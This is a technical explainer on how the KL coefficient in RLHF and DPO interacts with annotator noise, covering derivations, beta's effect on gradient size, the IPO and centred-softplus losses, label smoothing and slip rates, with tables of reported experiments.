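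Setting lambda = 1 can be interpreted without knowing T. The policy answers as one annotator would choose and makes mistakes at the annotator's rate. In units of utility, the effective coefficient is then T, so hurried annotators produce a more erratic policy. This is hard to defend if the noise comes from lapses of attention, which a model shouldn't reproduce. It is easier to defend if the noise reflects lasting disagreement about taste, because a smaller lambda would let the taste of a modest majority dominate the answers.

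The Bayesian reading doesn't require lambda = 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) keeps the coefficient in its proof and shows that the optimum is a posterior for every positive value. Korbak and colleagues set the coefficient to 1 in their derivation and remark that it "can be absorbed into r", which is again the joint rescaling of reward and coefficient. They also concede that their perspective offers limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters.

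### What the noise leaves alone

The ratio π*(y) / π_ref(y) increases with utility for any value of lambda times T, but a better response can still be less likely than a worse one. Suppose B is 100 times as likely as A under the reference policy, and A is better by 2 units. A becomes more likely than B only if exp(2 / (lambda · T)) exceeds 100, which means lambda times T must be below 0.43. With lambda = 0.3, this happens when T is 1 but not when T is 2.

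As long as a single T applies to all the comparisons, noise also leaves alone the set of policies that a developer can reach by varying lambda. The policy for lambda = 0.2 and T = 1 is the same as the one for lambda = 0.1 and T = 2. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that one optimal policy and the reference determine all the others. If π* is optimal for lambda, then the policy proportional to

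π_ref(y | x) · (π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^k

is optimal for lambda/k. Their method approximates this while the model is writing, by mixing the two models' scores for each next token, so a developer can try many strengths without retraining. In one demonstration, they asked for instructions for making a fake credit card. At k = 0 the model supplied them, at k = 1 it advised against the idea, and at k = 10 its warnings began to lose coherence.

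A developer can search this family for the policy that does best on a validation set without knowing T. The selected lambda is the best effective coefficient divided by T. If the annotators were twice as noisy but the utilities were the same, the search would select the same policy with half the lambda.

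## What does beta measure in DPO, and why does changing it do two things?

In RLHF, lambda and T affect the optimal policy only through their product. DPO replaces lambda with beta, and its optimal policy depends on beta times T in the same way. But a training run takes a limited number of steps, and beta also changes the size of those steps. A smaller beta therefore puts the optimal policy further from the reference policy and makes training move toward it more slowly.

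### The derivation with noise kept in

Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss by solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = lambda · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + lambda · log Z(x).

Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the reward of one response from that of another:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = lambda · Delta.

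With T set to 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives the annotator's choice a probability of sigmoid(lambda · Delta). Lambda is called beta in DPO, which adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The annotators themselves choose with probability sigmoid((u(y_w) − u(y_l)) / T). With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough network, the fitted log-odds equal the real ones, so

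beta · Delta = (u(y_w) − u(y_l)) / T.

The policy margin is therefore the utility gap divided by beta times T, which makes beta times T the effective KL coefficient.

Kruzhilov, whose lambda is already the effective KL coefficient, starts from a utility gap of lambda times Delta. Dividing by the annotators' noise scale s_a turns the choice probability into sigmoid((lambda / s_a) · Delta), and comparing this with the DPO loss gives

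beta = lambda / s_a.

Here s_a is T, so the effective coefficient is again beta times T.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO matches RLHF only if the RLHF-optimal policy makes the better response the more likely one. This condition fails when the reference policy favours the worse response by a log-probability difference larger than the utility gap divided by beta times T. The derivation above doesn't need the condition, because the subtraction works whichever response the policy favours. When the condition fails, RLHF also leaves the worse response more likely, and they accept this as the correct trade-off for its objective. Their stronger point is that the DPO loss can keep falling while the policy still favours the worse response, because delta measures improvement over the reference policy.

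### Why a sweep over beta can't find the noise

Suppose 73% of annotators pick A over B, which is a log-odds of 1. With beta at 0.1, the fitted Delta is 10. If T is 1, the responses are 1 unit of utility apart and the effective KL coefficient is 0.1. If T is 2, they are 2 units apart and the effective coefficient is 0.2, but the policy is the same.

Now a developer tries beta = 0.2, which halves Delta to 5, and the new model does better on a validation set. There are two ways to describe the change:

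| Description of the move from 0.1 to 0.2 | Assumed T before and after | Effective KL coefficient before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger KL penalty | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Annotators assumed to be less noisy | 1 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.1 |

Both rows give the same loss for every comparison and every policy. The sweep shows that 0.2 works better than 0.1 on this validation set, but it can't show whether the policy needed a tighter penalty or the annotators were more careful than the developer had assumed.

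Published accounts disagree even about whether a larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference. In their code, Rafailov and colleagues describe beta as a "temperature controlling strength of KL penalty", so a larger value should keep the policy closer. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025), which trained a model to write nursing notes on heart failure, describes it the same way. But He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP^2DPO*, associate smaller values with softer updates and "tighter anchoring to the reference distribution". *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) states that a smaller beta weakens the preference signal and that a larger one can make updates too aggressive. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, call beta both the strength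 of the KL penalty and the inverse temperature of a classifier that predicts which response people prefer.

The two small experiments can't settle which reading is right. The nursing study tried beta values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and got almost the same perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) each time, between 13.98 and 14.20. The study of small models found beta = 0.2 best for detecting paraphrases, but described the differences as modest. The equation for Delta supports the first reading for a policy that has reached the optimum, while the second makes more sense for a policy that is still approaching it.

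### Beta in the gradient

Many pairs have only one label, so their loss, −log sigmoid(beta · Delta), has no minimum and keeps falling as Delta grows. Yang and colleagues cite work from 2024 which found that the rewards implied by DPO tend towards infinity, sometimes leaving even the preferred responses with almost no probability. In practice, Delta stops growing partly because of the labels on similar pairs and partly because training ends.

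Differentiating the loss with respect to Delta gives

gradient = −beta · sigmoid(−beta · Delta).

The minus sign means training raises Delta. Beta appears twice. The beta in front multiplies the whole gradient, and the beta inside the sigmoid determines how large Delta must be before the gradient fades. He and colleagues call these effects scale and saturation, respectively. They also prove that giving different pairs different betas is not equivalent to giving them different weights in the loss, since a weight changes only the scale.

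Training starts with Delta at 0, where the sigmoid is one half and the gradient has size beta/2. Reducing beta from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore cuts the starting gradient from 0.05 to 0.005. The gradient falls to about a tenth of its starting size when beta times Delta reaches 3, so the same reduction in beta raises the Delta at which this happens from 30 to 300.

The factor in front matters most under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest way to train a network. SGD calculates the gradient on a small batch of examples and changes each parameter by the gradient times a chosen learning rate. Considering one pair by itself, Kruzhilov shows that a single step raises its margin by roughly

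learning rate · g² · beta · sigmoid(−beta · Delta),

where g measures how strongly the margin responds to the network's parameters. Halving beta at the start of training therefore has the same effect as halving the learning rate.

Kruzhilov checked this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter chat model, using HelpSteer3, a dataset with about 36,000 human comparisons for training. Averaged over five random seeds, the first recorded gradient was 4.12 millionths per parameter at beta = 0.0005 and 16.4 millionths at beta = 0.002. Across a twentyfold range of beta, the gradient divided by beta stayed constant to within about 2%.

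If the annotators' errors are Gaussian, Φ replaces the logistic curve and the loss becomes −log Φ(beta · Delta), but its gradient still has beta in front. In IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, the starting gradient is instead 1/beta.

### Where training stalls

Kruzhilov describes the end of training with a threshold, tau. Once the gradient for a pair is smaller than tau, further steps don't noticeably change its margin. Tau represents the combined effects of the randomness of small batches, the gradual reduction of the learning rate and the limited number of steps.

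To find the margin at which a pair stalls, set beta · sigmoid(−beta · Delta) equal to tau. Since sigmoid(−z) is 1 / (1 + exp(z)), this means that 1 + exp(beta · Delta) = beta / tau, and so

stopping margin = (1/beta) · log(beta/tau − 1).

While a pair's margin is zero or above, its gradient is at most beta/2, which is its value at the start of training. If beta is below 2 · tau, even this maximum is below the threshold tau, and the policy never starts to change. Kruzhilov calls this range of beta the dead zone.

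Above the dead zone, the stopping margin rises and then falls. Writing v for beta/tau − 1 turns it into log(v) / (tau · (1 + v)). Its slope is zero when log(v) = 1 + 1/v, which happens at v ≈ 3.59. The policy therefore moves furthest at

beta ≈ 4.6 · tau,

where the stopping margin is about 0.28/tau. For much larger values of beta, it shrinks roughly as log(beta/tau)/beta. To the left of the peak, lowering beta keeps the policy closer to the reference, as He and colleagues describe. To the right, lowering beta lets it move further, as the KL reading predicts.

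The formula for the stopping margin includes neither the utility gap nor T, because it treats one pair with one label. Annotator noise can still limit the margin when similar pairs have contradictory labels, which push the policy in opposite directions. So beta times T describes the policy that training would eventually approach, while beta, tau and the learning rate can determine how close training gets to it.

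### The sweep on HelpSteer3

Kruzhilov tested the predicted shape by training the same Qwen model with 14 values of beta. Each run used SGD with a peak learning rate of 0.0002, batches of 24 comparisons and six passes over the data. The table shows seven of the 14 beta values. The predicted margins use tau = 0.0006, which is close to Kruzhilov's estimate from the location of the peak. The measured margins are averages over held-out comparisons.

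| Beta | Runs | Predicted stopping margin | Measured mean margin | KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 4 | none (dead zone) | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 4 | none (dead zone) | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 4 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 5 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

The KL divergence rises from 0.04 nats per token at the smallest beta to 1.00 at 0.0025, then falls to 0.02 at 0.2. If beta acted only as a KL coefficient, the smallest value would give the largest divergence. Reducing beta from 0.01 to 0.002 increased the measured margin, as expected, but only by a factor of 1.6, whereas the ideal margin should grow by a factor of five.

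The formula predicts the shape of the margin curve better than the size of the margins. Over most of the range, the measured margins are between a quarter and a third of the predicted ones, so Kruzhilov needed a free scaling factor of about 0.35 to fit the curve to the data. The policy also moved in the dead zone, by 0.35 nats per token at beta = 0.001, and Kruzhilov attributes movement there to random updates and finite-sample effects. Estimating tau from the location of the peak gives 0.00060, and from the shape of the curve, 0.00064. Both estimates come from the same sweep, so their agreement doesn't show that the formula would predict the results of a new sweep.

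The peak is also well below the usual range for beta of 0.01 to 0.2. Within that range, every increase in beta reduced the divergence, so a developer who tried only those values would have seen nothing unusual. The peak may be at a higher beta in other runs. In Kruzhilov's model, tau is inversely proportional to the learning rate if the random variation in the margin stays the same, so a learning rate ten times lower would move the peak to about 0.03. The random variation would probably shrink too, so the exact figure is doubtful, but a run with too little training is still more likely to have a beta below the peak.

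In an earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the usual relationship between beta and KL divergence. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of beta. The final divergence clearly depended on beta, although the smallest model moved much further from its reference than the larger ones did at the same settings. Changing beta can therefore adjust the divergence within one set-up, but the same beta can give a different divergence in another.

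### What adaptive optimisers hide

Few developers would notice the change in step size, because they seldom train language models with plain SGD. Adam, AdamW and RMSprop divide each parameter's update by the recent typical size of its gradients. If changing beta makes every gradient ten times smaller, the divisor also shrinks tenfold and the step hardly changes. The original DPO experiments used RMSprop, so the standard recipe has always cancelled most of this effect.

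The cancellation is only approximate because Adam adds a tiny constant, usually 0.00000001, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. When beta is so small that the gradients are comparable in size to this constant, lowering beta further shrinks the steps. Kruzhilov calculated the beta at which the steps would be half their normal size. At the start of training, it was about 0.000011 for Mamba-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, and about 0.00000065 for the Qwen model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. Both thresholds fell during training as the gradients grew. With beta at 0.01, the constant would shorten Mamba-2's first steps by only about 0.1%.

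AdamW runs on UltraFeedback fit this account. Kruzhilov trained the Qwen model for six passes over the data, with five seeds for each of four betas. The model clearly learned at a beta of 0.001, but at 0.000001 and below, the loss stayed near its starting value of 0.69 and the KL divergence stayed near zero.

With an Adam-type optimiser and a beta of at least 0.01, the factor in front of the gradient should therefore make little difference. Saturation still matters, because the sigmoid changes the relative sizes of the gradients for different pairs and at different times, and dividing by a typical size doesn't undo that. The factor cancels less completely with gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update, or with a larger stabilising constant in the optimiser.

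Kruzhilov's evidence also comes from small models, with 2.7 to 4 billion parameters. All the runs used LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains small matrices added to it (33 million parameters for the Qwen model). The gradient formula applies to models of any size, but the location of the peak and the strength of the masking depend on how the margin responds to the parameters. Kruzhilov did not measure this for large models or for training that updates every parameter.

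### Equal losses, different policies

DPO losses are not comparable across values of beta, whichever optimiser is used, because the loss depends only on the product of beta and the policy's margin, Delta. For example, beta = 0.01 with Delta = 100 and beta = 0.02 with Delta = 50 both give a product of 1 and a loss of 0.31.

A policy that has learned less can have a lower loss. If beta is 0.001 and Delta is 100, the loss is 0.64, not far below the starting value. If beta is 0.1 and Delta is 10, the loss is 0.31. Someone choosing beta by the lowest validation loss would pick the second run, even though its margin is a tenth as large.

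Kruzhilov produced two such runs with the Qwen model on UltraFeedback, using SGD and averaging over four seeds. One used beta = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other used beta = 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0005. After six passes over the data, their validation losses were 0.5210 and 0.5219, but the first policy's KL divergence from the reference was about three times as large, at 0.81 nats per token compared with 0.28.

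The run at 0.02 did much better than the run at 0.01 on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a system's answers to a set of instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After a correction for length, the run at 0.02 won 62.4% of comparisons and the run at 0.01 won 48.6%. The policy that had moved further did worse, as one would expect if it had over-optimised. The judge was a smaller language model, Qwen2.5-14B, but the run at 0.02 also did slightly better on IFEval, which checks automatically whether a model has followed instructions, by 79.8% to 78.2% on the strictest measure.

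These losses match because the learning rate times beta is the same in both runs. By the formula for a single step, both margins start growing at the same speed. Beta times Delta grows faster in the run with the larger beta, so its gradient shrinks sooner. In the other run, the margin keeps growing until beta times Delta catches up, by which time the margin is about twice as large.

Kruzhilov repeated the comparison with other models and data. The two runs in each pair had the same product of learning rate and beta. The last column gives the ratio that the bell-curve formula for KL would predict for two optimal policies. Under that formula, halving the coefficient quadruples the divergence.

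| Data and model | Betas | Largest gap in validation loss | Measured KL ratio | Bell-curve prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.005 | 2.9 to 4.1 | 4 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.003 | about 10 | 4 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.008 | 6.2 to 8.0 | 9 |
| Anthropic dialogues, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.030 | 1.8 to 3.1 | 9 |

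The last three rows each come from a single seed. On the Anthropic dialogues, the losses didn't coincide, and Kruzhilov suggests that the noisy data and the large movement of both policies kept one policy from catching up with the other. The ratios also vary too much to work out the divergence from beta alone, so a developer has to measure it.

Kruzhilov compares runs by the average of −log sigmoid(log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)) over held-out comparisons, leaving out each run's own beta. This average falls as the policy more strongly favours the responses annotators preferred, so it measures how far training has gone, but not whether training that far was beneficial. In the 2024 experiments with Pythia, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward was closely related to how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries.

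### The centred-softplus loss

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the DPO loss by beta and shift it so that it starts at zero:

loss = (1/beta) · log((1 + exp(−beta · Delta)) / 2).

The name comes from softplus, the function log(1 + exp(z)). Dividing a loss by a positive number and subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy minimises it, so the optimum is the same as for ordinary DPO. The gradient becomes

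−sigmoid(−beta · Delta),

which starts at one half for every value of beta. Beta still sets the margin at which the gradient fades, but no longer multiplies the step. If training stalls when this gradient reaches a threshold tau, now a number below one half, the stopping margin is (1/beta) · log((1 − tau)/tau). It has no dead zone and no peak, and halving beta always doubles it.

Under SGD, a developer can get the same result from ordinary DPO by dividing the learning rate by beta. Kruzhilov used this equivalence to test the derivation. In eight paired runs on HelpSteer3 with beta = 0.01, ordinary DPO won 54.7% of length-corrected AlpacaEval comparisons and the new loss won 55.5%. None of the measures differed significantly, although eight pairs are too few to rule out a small difference. On UltraFeedback, the new loss reproduced the gap between the two betas, with win rates of 49.4% and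 63.4%. Kruzhilov presents the loss as a clearer parameterisation and does not claim it beats well-tuned DPO.

The loss curve does change. In a shorter pair of runs on UltraFeedback, the final training losses were −17.5 for beta = 0.01 and −9.0 for beta = 0.02, whereas the ordinary losses had been almost identical. This change in the curve is probably the main benefit for anyone using Adam, because Adam already cancels most of the effect of multiplying a loss by a constant.

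As beta approaches zero, the ordinary DPO loss becomes a constant and the model learns nothing from it, while the new centred loss becomes −Delta/2 and can still train the model. Minimising −Delta/2 pushes the margin up without bound, and Kruzhilov found training at beta = 0 less stable than at any positive value.

Separating the step size from beta does not change the product of beta and T. Halving beta would still offset a doubling of T, and would no longer slow the first training steps, but a developer would still have to know that T had doubled. Kruzhilov states that distinguishing the KL coefficient from the annotators' noise requires a fixed unit of reward or some other information from outside the comparisons.

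## What else sets the scale of a learned reward?

If a reward model learned u/T exactly, the scale of its scores would depend only on the differences in utility and the annotators' noise. Real reward models depart from u/T. Unanimous labels increase the spread of the scores without limit, and disagreement among annotators reduces it. The length of training and the choice of loss also affect the scale. So even a developer who knew the utilities couldn't infer the annotators' noise from the size of the scores.

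### Unanimous labels

Log-odds grow without bound as agreement approaches 100%. They are 2.2 at 90% agreement, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as going from 50% to 91%.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty loses its effect when annotators all agree. If every annotator picks A over B, the Bradley-Terry model can match that probability of 1 only with an infinite reward gap. The factor exp(gap / lambda) in the optimal policy is then infinite however large the developer makes the KL coefficient lambda, so the policy never answers B.

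Unanimity is common in small samples. If 80% of all annotators would pick A, the true log-odds is 1.39, but three annotators will all pick A about half the time. Most pairs in real reward-modelling data have only one label, so their labels are always unanimous. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proves that a fully fitted reward converges to the truth with unlimited comparisons but can predict new comparisons very badly when there are few. In the proof, a single recorded choice has a fair chance of contradicting the true preference, and the fitted reward then gives that choice far too high a probability.

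Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three possible responses and one label per pair: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. They trained a tiny policy with DPO for 18,000 steps at several values of beta, and at each value it ended up always answering A. In a second example, a response that had never won fell to zero probability, again regardless of beta. They expect the second case to be much more common in real data, where many responses appear only once.

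### What IPO bounds and what it leaves open

Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the preference probability itself where DPO uses its log-odds. The loss for one comparison is (Delta − 1/(2 · beta))², up to a constant factor. Suppose a share P of annotators picks A over B, and let Delta be the policy margin of A over B. When an annotator picks B, the margin of the picked response is −Delta, so the average loss is

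P · (Delta − 1/(2 · beta))² + (1 − P) · (Delta + 1/(2 · beta))².

Setting its slope to zero gives

Delta = (P − 1/2) / beta.

P can't exceed 1, so the margin can't exceed 1/(2 · beta).

| Share picking A | Log-odds | DPO margin at beta = 0.1 | IPO margin at beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 11 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 5.0 |

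When annotators unanimously prefer response A to response B and the reference policy gives each 50%, IPO's optimal policy chooses A 62% of the time at beta = 1 and 99.3% at beta = 0.1, so the coefficient again controls how far the policy moves from the reference. In the three-response experiment, IPO stayed close to the reference when beta was large. None of these experiments involved a language model, so they establish the mechanism but not how much it matters in practice.

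Annotator noise still affects the margin in IPO, because P is still sigmoid(d / T) for a utility gap d. At beta = 0.1, raising T from 1 to 2 cuts the margin from 2.3 to 1.2 for a pair with d = 1, but only from 5.0 to 4.5 for a clear pair with d = 6. In DPO, a developer could offset the doubled noise exactly by halving beta. In IPO, halving beta would bring the first pair's margin to 2.4, close to its original value, but raise the second pair's to 9.1, so no single change of beta restores the original policy.

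The formula also applies only to a pair taken alone. With many responses, P − 1/2 becomes the difference between the average win rates of A and B against the responses in the dataset. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives IPO's optimum as a function of the preference probabilities, the reference policy and how the developer sampled the responses for comparison. Suppose T is 1 and A and B have utilities of 2 and 1. Against responses with a utility of 1.5, they win 62% and 38% of the time. Against responses with a utility of −2, they win 98% and 95% of the time. The margin between A and B is about eight times smaller in the second case, although the annotators and beta are the same.

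Rho (2025) raises a different objection in *Margin Adaptive DPO*. When each pair has one label, IPO's target margin is 1/(2 · beta) for every pair, whether the preference was slight or overwhelming. The network can recover the differences in P only by generalizing across similar pairs.

### Pooled disagreement

Suppose half the annotators pick A over B 95% of the time and the other half pick at random. The two groups' log-odds of picking A are 2.94 and 0, which average 1.47. Pooled together, the annotators pick A 72.5% of the time, which gives log-odds of only 0.97. A group whose members all had log-odds of 1.47 would give about the same figure if they became 1.5 times as noisy, so a developer who assumed the annotators were alike could mistake the differences between them for extra noise.

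The sigmoid flattens near 100%, so strong preferences count for less in an average of probabilities than in an average of log-odds. The same effect occurs in logistic regression, where it's called attenuation. Leaving out a variable that affects the outcome pulls the other coefficients towards zero, even if the missing variable is unrelated to them. In ordinary linear regression, leaving out an unrelated variable doesn't have this effect. Here the missing variable is the annotator's identity. If individual log-odds are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the pooled share is 65% and the fitted gap is 0.61.

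The gaps don't all shrink by the same factor, so this is more than a change of unit. If every annotator picked C over D 81% of the time, the average log-odds would again be 1.47, and so would the fitted gap. The fitted gap for the disputed preference would therefore be a third smaller than the gap for the shared one.

Pooling can also produce preferences that no single set of Bradley-Terry scores fits exactly. Suppose the careful half of the annotators have log-odds of 2.94 for A over B and for B over C, and so 5.89 for A over C, while the other half still pick at random. The pooled log-odds are 0.97, 0.97 and 1.09, but under Bradley-Terry the third would have to be the sum of the first two, 1.94. The fitted gap between A and B therefore depends on which pairs the dataset contains. It is 0.97 with only the first two pairs and 0.71 with all three equally often.

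*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves more generally that, when the log-odds are small, the fitted reward is approximately a weighted least-squares fit to the annotators' log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. The reward's scale therefore depends partly on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

Opposed preferences can cancel completely. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) simulates two annotators with strong but opposite tastes, whose pooled choices are close to 50% over much of the range. These pooled labels look like those of annotators who have no preference between the responses, and a reward model that assumes a single annotator captures neither annotator's tastes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a theorem that two-way comparisons alone can't identify such a mixture of annotator types,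 and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

Developers can also raise the scale by aggregating votes before training. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compares reward models trained on all the annotations with ones trained on aggregated labels. If each annotator independently picks A with probability 72.5%, a majority of three picks it 81% of the time, which raises the log-odds from 0.97 to 1.48. A majority of five raises them to 1.89, even though the annotators and their noise are the same.

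### How long training lasts

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF may suffer less from unanimous preferences than DPO does because its reward models underfit them. The ideal reward gap for a unanimous pair is infinite, but real reward models learn a finite one, which keeps the KL penalty effective. The size of many gaps therefore depends on when training stopped.

For a single pair with one label, each training step raises the gap g by roughly k · sigmoid(−g), where k combines the learning rate with the network's sensitivity. Once g is large, this is close to k · exp(−g), so g grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, and training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to it. Similarly, the gaps keep growing across a whole dataset if the model can rank every pair correctly (statisticians call such data separable), because scaling up all the scores then always lowers the loss.

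Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, ends this growth. In the simplest case, the gap equals a single parameter w and the penalty is c · w² / 2. Growth stops where sigmoid(−w) = c · w, so the same labels give a gap of 3.4 for c = 0.01 and 5.2 for c = 0.001. Model size probably raises the scale too, because a larger network can rank more of its training pairs correctly.

Aouad and colleagues ran some of their experiments without annotator noise. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator and always recorded the response it scored higher as the winner. T was therefore zero, and u/T was infinite for every pair with a real difference. One pass over the data still produced finite scores, which they could put into the formula for the optimal policy. The scale of those scores can't have come from annotator noise. In their noisy experiments, 33.6% of the 300,000 labels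 differed from the noiseless ones.

Direct measurements of how reward gaps grow are harder to find, but *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides good indirect evidence that they grow during training. The final layer of a reward model calculates the score from a long vector, the hidden state. The reward gap between two responses is the length of the final layer's weight vector, times the distance between the two hidden states, times the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the difference of the hidden states. During one pass over 51,200 comparisons, the distance between the hidden states of picked and rejected responses grew steadily, and so did its spread. The weight vector's length was still near 1 at the end. This evidence is indirect because the gap also depends on the angle.

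*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that in reward models trained on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, scores jumped at the end of an epoch (a full pass over the data) while the training loss fell, yet the difference between picked and rejected responses stayed largely the same. Raising the scores of both responses to a prompt equally can't lower the loss, so at least some score gaps in the training data must have changed. Inflated scores and inflated gaps are probably partly separate, and a developer who watches only the average score could confuse them.

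Training also widens some reward gaps faster than others. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the gradient for a pair is the prediction error multiplied by a factor that grows with the distance between the two hidden states. If only the final layer is trained, one step changes a pair's reward gap in proportion to the square of that distance, so doubling the distance quadruples the change. In their measurements, pairs of correct and subtly wrong reasoning had the closest hidden states and received the weakest updates. After a limited number of steps, such a pair can have a smaller reward gap than an unsafe answer paired with a refusal, even if annotators were equally sure about both.

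They counteract this by weighting each pair by the inverse of its distance. Accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, rose by about 5 percentage points, averaged over five seeds. Hong and colleagues instead add a penalty meant to restrain extreme scores. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the strongest setting raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% and lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a penalty that resists further growth as the predicted probability nears 1, which guarantees a finite optimum. Developers may choose any of these methods to improve accuracy, but each can also change the effect of a given lambda.

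### Label smoothing and random slips

Label smoothing is a simpler way to keep scores finite. The developer treats each label as if it had a probability alpha of being the wrong way round:

loss = −(1 − alpha) · log sigmoid(g) − alpha · log sigmoid(−g).

For a pair with one label, the smoothed loss is lowest when the reward gap g satisfies sigmoid(g) = 1 − alpha. With alpha = 0.1, the value Xie and colleagues used, the gap stops growing at log(9), or about 2.2. Smoothing also reduces gaps that were already finite. If 73% of annotators agree on a pair, its gap is 0.78 instead of 1.

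Smoothing reduced accuracy somewhat in their tests. The average RewardBench score fell from 72.3% to 70.0% for a reward model based on Gemma 2B and from 75.2% to 74.4% for one based on Llama 3.2 3B, though the 0.8-point drop for the Llama model could be due to chance. They attribute the loss to weaker updates, since smoothing reduces the gradient even for pairs that the model still gets wrong.

Label smoothing puts errors into the loss whether or not annotators make them. Real annotators do sometimes click the wrong button or stop reading. Suppose that with probability s, the slip rate, an annotator answers at random, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model. Then

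P = s/2 + (1 − s) · sigmoid(d / T).

With s = 10%, agreement can't rise above 95%, because half of the random answers are wrong. The log-odds can't rise above 2.9. (An alpha of 0.1 means that 10% of labels are wrong, which corresponds to a slip rate of 20%.) A reward model that ignores slips compresses its scale at the top:

| True gap, d / T | Share picking the better response when s = 10% | Fitted reward gap |
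|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 84% | 1.68 |
| 5 | 94% | 2.82 |
| 10 | 95% | 2.94 |

Unlike T, the slip rate s can be estimated from comparisons. It is a unitless probability, so multiplying u and T by the same number does not change it. Changing T also can't reproduce its effect, because as d grows, sigmoid(d / T) approaches 1 for any T, while P levels off at 1 − s/2. To estimate s, a developer could include pairs in which one response is obviously better. If annotators got 50 of 1,000 such pairs wrong, the estimated slip rate would be 10%, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

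Agreement of 95% on one pair doesn't show that annotators slip, since annotators who never slip would also reach 95% on a pair with a true gap of 2.9. One test for slips is whether agreement stops rising on clearer pairs. A second test uses three responses. If annotators pick A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, then without slips the two log-odds add up to 4.4, and they should pick A over C 98.8% of the time. With a slip rate of 10%, they would do so only 94.7% of the time. The first test requires the obvious pairs to be obvious to everyone, and the second relies on the logistic shape of the Bradley-Terry model. A group in which half the annotators always answer at random also has a ceiling, at 75%, and it can't be distinguished from a group in which everyone slips half the time unless the votes are labelled by annotator.

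Once s is known, the share that annotators would have reached without slips is (P − s/2) / (1 − s). The log-odds of this share is d / T, but T is still unknown.

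## Can one coefficient serve annotators and prompts with different noise?

So far, T has been a single number for a whole dataset. In practice, some annotators are more careful than others, and some questions are harder to judge. If T depends on the prompt, the learned reward is r = u/T(x), and a single KL coefficient lambda acts like lambda times T(x). Training then holds the policy closer to the reference on prompts that are hard to judge, even if answer quality matters just as much there.

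### Equal gaps, unequal noise

Suppose one prompt asks for a bug fix, which annotators can check by running the code, and another asks whether two drugs are safe to take together. For both prompts, response A is better than response B by one unit of utility, and the reference policy gives each response a probability of 50%. The developer sets lambda to 0.5.

| | Bug fix | Drug question |
|---|---|---|
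| Noise temperature T | 0.5 | 2 |
| Share of annotators picking A | 88% | 62% |
| Reward gap | 2 | 0.5 |
| lambda times T | 0.25 | 1 |
| Trained policy's share of A | 98% | 73% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.60 | 0.11 |

Changing lambda can't remove this difference, because the two effective coefficients are always in the ratio 4 to 1. At lambda = 0.125, the policy would answer the drug question with A 98% of the time. But its odds of giving A for the bug fix would rise to about 9 million to one, and overstating the bug fix's reward gap by 0.5 would multiply those odds by 55.

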